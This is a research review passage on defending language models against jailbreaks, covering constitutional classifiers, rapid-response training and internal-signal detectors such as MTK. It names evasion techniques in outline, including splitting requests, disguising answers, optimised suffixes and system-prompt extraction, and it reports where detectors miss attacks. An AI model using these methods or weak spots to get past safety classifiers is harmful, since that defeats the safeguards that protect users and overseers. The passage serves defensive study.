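Anthropic's constitutional classifiers ignore the attack type when they make a decision. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built them in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.
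2. A language model without safety training generated requests and answers of each kind.
3. Automated tools translated and paraphrased these examples, and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques.
4. They trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output as it appears, so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway.

Only the third step uses knowledge of attack types, to vary the training data. Training on more kinds of transformation generally made the classifiers more robust.

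Sharma and colleagues first offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was too strict to use.

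A later version was much more practical. On 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques absent from the training data, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. Refusals on 5,000 real conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The 86% is high partly because Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. On a random sample of the participants' prompts, the success rate was about 14% with safety training alone and 0.5% with the prototype's two classifiers.

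The most successful participants mostly rephrased questions until they seemed harmless, or elicited long answers that the automatic grader scored highly. None of the successful reports used a well-known universal jailbreak. An attacker facing this design has to disguise the harmful request itself, because changing only the text around it is not enough.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two ways to get past classifiers that check the question and the answer separately. One splits a harmful request into pieces scattered through a harmless text, and the other has the model answer in disguised terms that make sense only alongside the question. They replaced the separate checks with an "exchange" classifier, which judges the answer together with the question, instead of training a detector for each attack.

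They then reduced the compute the system needs by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal signals. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. This is a kind of routing based on how suspicious an exchange looks, not on the type of attack.

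The table compares the systems. A high-risk hole is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk holes | Attempts | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
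| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two-stage version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. Together they had 8 holes in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate, which is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps. Testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The refusal figures include some requests that the system was right to refuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals is probably lower than the table's figures.

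Disguising an attack weakens it in text, as supporters of PROTECTOR argue it does in images. Cunningham and colleagues tested a model on difficult science questions, using two attacks that split up requests and disguise answers. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that a clever attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

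### Learning a new attack from one example

Peng and colleagues start from the assumption that no guard will stop every new attack, and ask how fast a defender can recover. Their method works as follows:

1. The defender finds one successful example of a new strategy.
2. A language model writes many variants that use the same strategy for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The defender trains the guard on the variants and on harmless prompts.

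They tested six attack strategies against three language models. With one example of each strategy, the defence cut the success rate of further attacks by an average of 99.6%. For altered versions, such as a cipher attack with a different code, the reduction was 93.6%. Across both groups, about 1.3% of attacks still succeeded, which would put the success rate of the altered versions before the defence very roughly at 40%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

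Much of the guard's effectiveness comes from training on the variants. When it was trained on repeated copies of the original examples instead, about 12% of attacks succeeded. Another method had a language model write text patterns to filter out each known attack. It worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered versions than the trained guard did, as one would expect if the patterns matched only surface features of each attack.

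In rapid response, the defender uses the attack type to organise the training data, but the guard only has to decide whether a prompt is safe. The defender identifies the type after the attack, when there is more time and a person can check the result. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can tell afterwards which answers were harmful. They also warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

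The defender also has to notice that an attack is new. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this automatically by measuring how far a prompt lies from familiar ones and updating the guard when the distance is large. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) objects that harmful content resembling ordinary traffic may never trigger an update. It also criticises guards that store past attacks and look them up, because they cannot recognise an attack until it has been stored, and then generalise weakly to its variants.

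### Leaving out one family of attacks

Peng and colleagues' altered attacks were new versions of strategies the guard had seen. A harder test leaves a whole family of attacks out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) runs this test on attacks that try to make a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. It trains a detector, AdvGuard, on three of four attack families and tests it on the fourth. AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks and raised no false alarms.

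This is excellent transfer, but all four families have the same goal. AdvGuard may have learned to recognise that goal, which would make it more like a harm classifier than an attack classifier. Each test also included only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, six times the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system refuses, could have gone unnoticed.

Broader tests are less encouraging. *DoubtProbe* (2026) argues that nobody can list all jailbreaks in advance, so detectors trained on known ones may lag behind new ones or learn quirks of the training examples. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites evidence of such quirks in prompt-injection detectors. The detectors scored several points higher on ordinary tests than on a dataset left out of training, and many of the features they used were specific to one dataset. Several commercial detectors also failed on instructions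 hidden in documents.

A left-out test should also include harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses one test set in which the harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks, and another in which they don't. A detector that only reacts to suspicious words would do much worse on the first set.

### Detecting attacks from inside the model

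Another group of detectors reads the signals inside the language model as it processes a prompt. Their designers hope that different attacks look more alike in these signals than in their text. Kadali and Papalexakis trained classifiers on these signals to find the layers where jailbreaks stand out most, then skipped those layers when the model ran. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, this blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They expect that covering more attacks will require examples of more kinds of attack.

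Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, try to avoid that requirement. Their detector, MTK, trains on no jailbreaks and assumes no knowledge of the attack type. It compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful reference prompts:

1. At every layer, MTK ranks the reference prompts by how close their internal signals are to those of the new prompt.
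2. It records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones.
3. An anomaly detector, trained on harmless prompts, flags sequences of ranks that look unusual.

The average rank at a layer is

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k,

where k is 10 and mⱼ is the number of harmful references that are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. If no harmful references are closer, r is 5.5. If 20 are closer than all ten harmless ones, r is 25.5. A jailbreak may look harmful at some layers and harmless at others, so MTK uses the whole sequence.

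With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, MTK caught 95% of optimised-suffix attacks on Llama-2. It wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that mention sensitive subjects, while a rival that caught 99% of attacks flagged 55% of those prompts. MTK had an advantage because a quarter of its harmless references came from the same collection as the sensitive prompts. But adding such prompts to its rivals' training data usually made the rivals miss more attacks.

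Zhang and colleagues also attacked MTK and four older detectors with full knowledge of how each one worked. The older detectors caught none of the attacks on Vicuna, another open model, which is consistent with the poor record of image detectors. MTK caught 85% on Vicuna and 76% on Llama-2. These figures may overstate MTK's strength, because its ranks give an attacker no gradient to follow and the attacks had to rely on approximations.

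Their estimate that 17% of attacks on Llama-2 both fooled the model and escaped MTK is also uncertain. They multiplied the 72% that fooled the model by the 24% that escaped MTK, which is correct only if the two outcomes are independent. The true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

### A retest by attack family

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) retested MTK and three other internal detectors on twelve jailbreak families, using published attacks that were not designed to evade the detectors. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. MTK's average AUROC was still above 0.91 on all four language models, but this measure misses two problems.

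The first problem is false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, but it flagged 12–27% of prompts from real users. When they set the threshold on real traffic instead, MTK caught 55–74% of attacks on average. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on any model.

The second problem is uneven coverage. One attack family combines a prompt template with an optimised suffix. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of these attacks at the 5% setting, despite an AUROC of 0.918. In a version of the test with 850 different requests, MTK caught 0.7% of attacks with the suffix and 96.9% of attacks without it.

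Cunningham and colleagues' probe did far better in their own tests. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of some 7,000 attempts by human attackers succeeded. Their probe was trained on many transformed examples, covered only a few dangerous subjects, and could read the answer as well as the prompt. The probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested was trained on plain harmful requests and read only the prompt. These differences probably matter more than the decision to look inside the model.

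Tehabsim and colleagues then gave MTK information about one attack type by replacing 200 of its harmful reference prompts with examples structured like the template-and-suffix attack. In a control version, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. The table shows the share of attacks caught at the 5% setting.

| Language model | Target attack, control | Target attack, with examples | Other 11 families, control | Other 11 families, with examples |
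|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On three models, the examples greatly improved detection of the target attack, and the average over all twelve families rose by two to seven points. On Mistral, they didn't help with the target attack, and the average fell from 41% to 11%. Adding knowledge of one attack to a shared detector can therefore weaken it against others, much as training an image classifier on one attack type can.

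A separate specialist detector avoids that conflict. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a simple filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Even at the 1% setting, it caught every template-and-suffix attack on three of the four models, though it caught only 12–17% of attacks on average. A defender could run it alongside a general detector and refuse when either flags the input, without identifying the attack first.

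These results don't directly compare a guard given attack-type labels with one that isn't. That comparison would need two copies of the same guard, with the same training examples and false-alarm rate, and labels for only one copy. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Tehabsim and colleagues report such a test, although it would be convenient to run on Peng and colleagues' benchmark, which already sorts its attacks by strategy.
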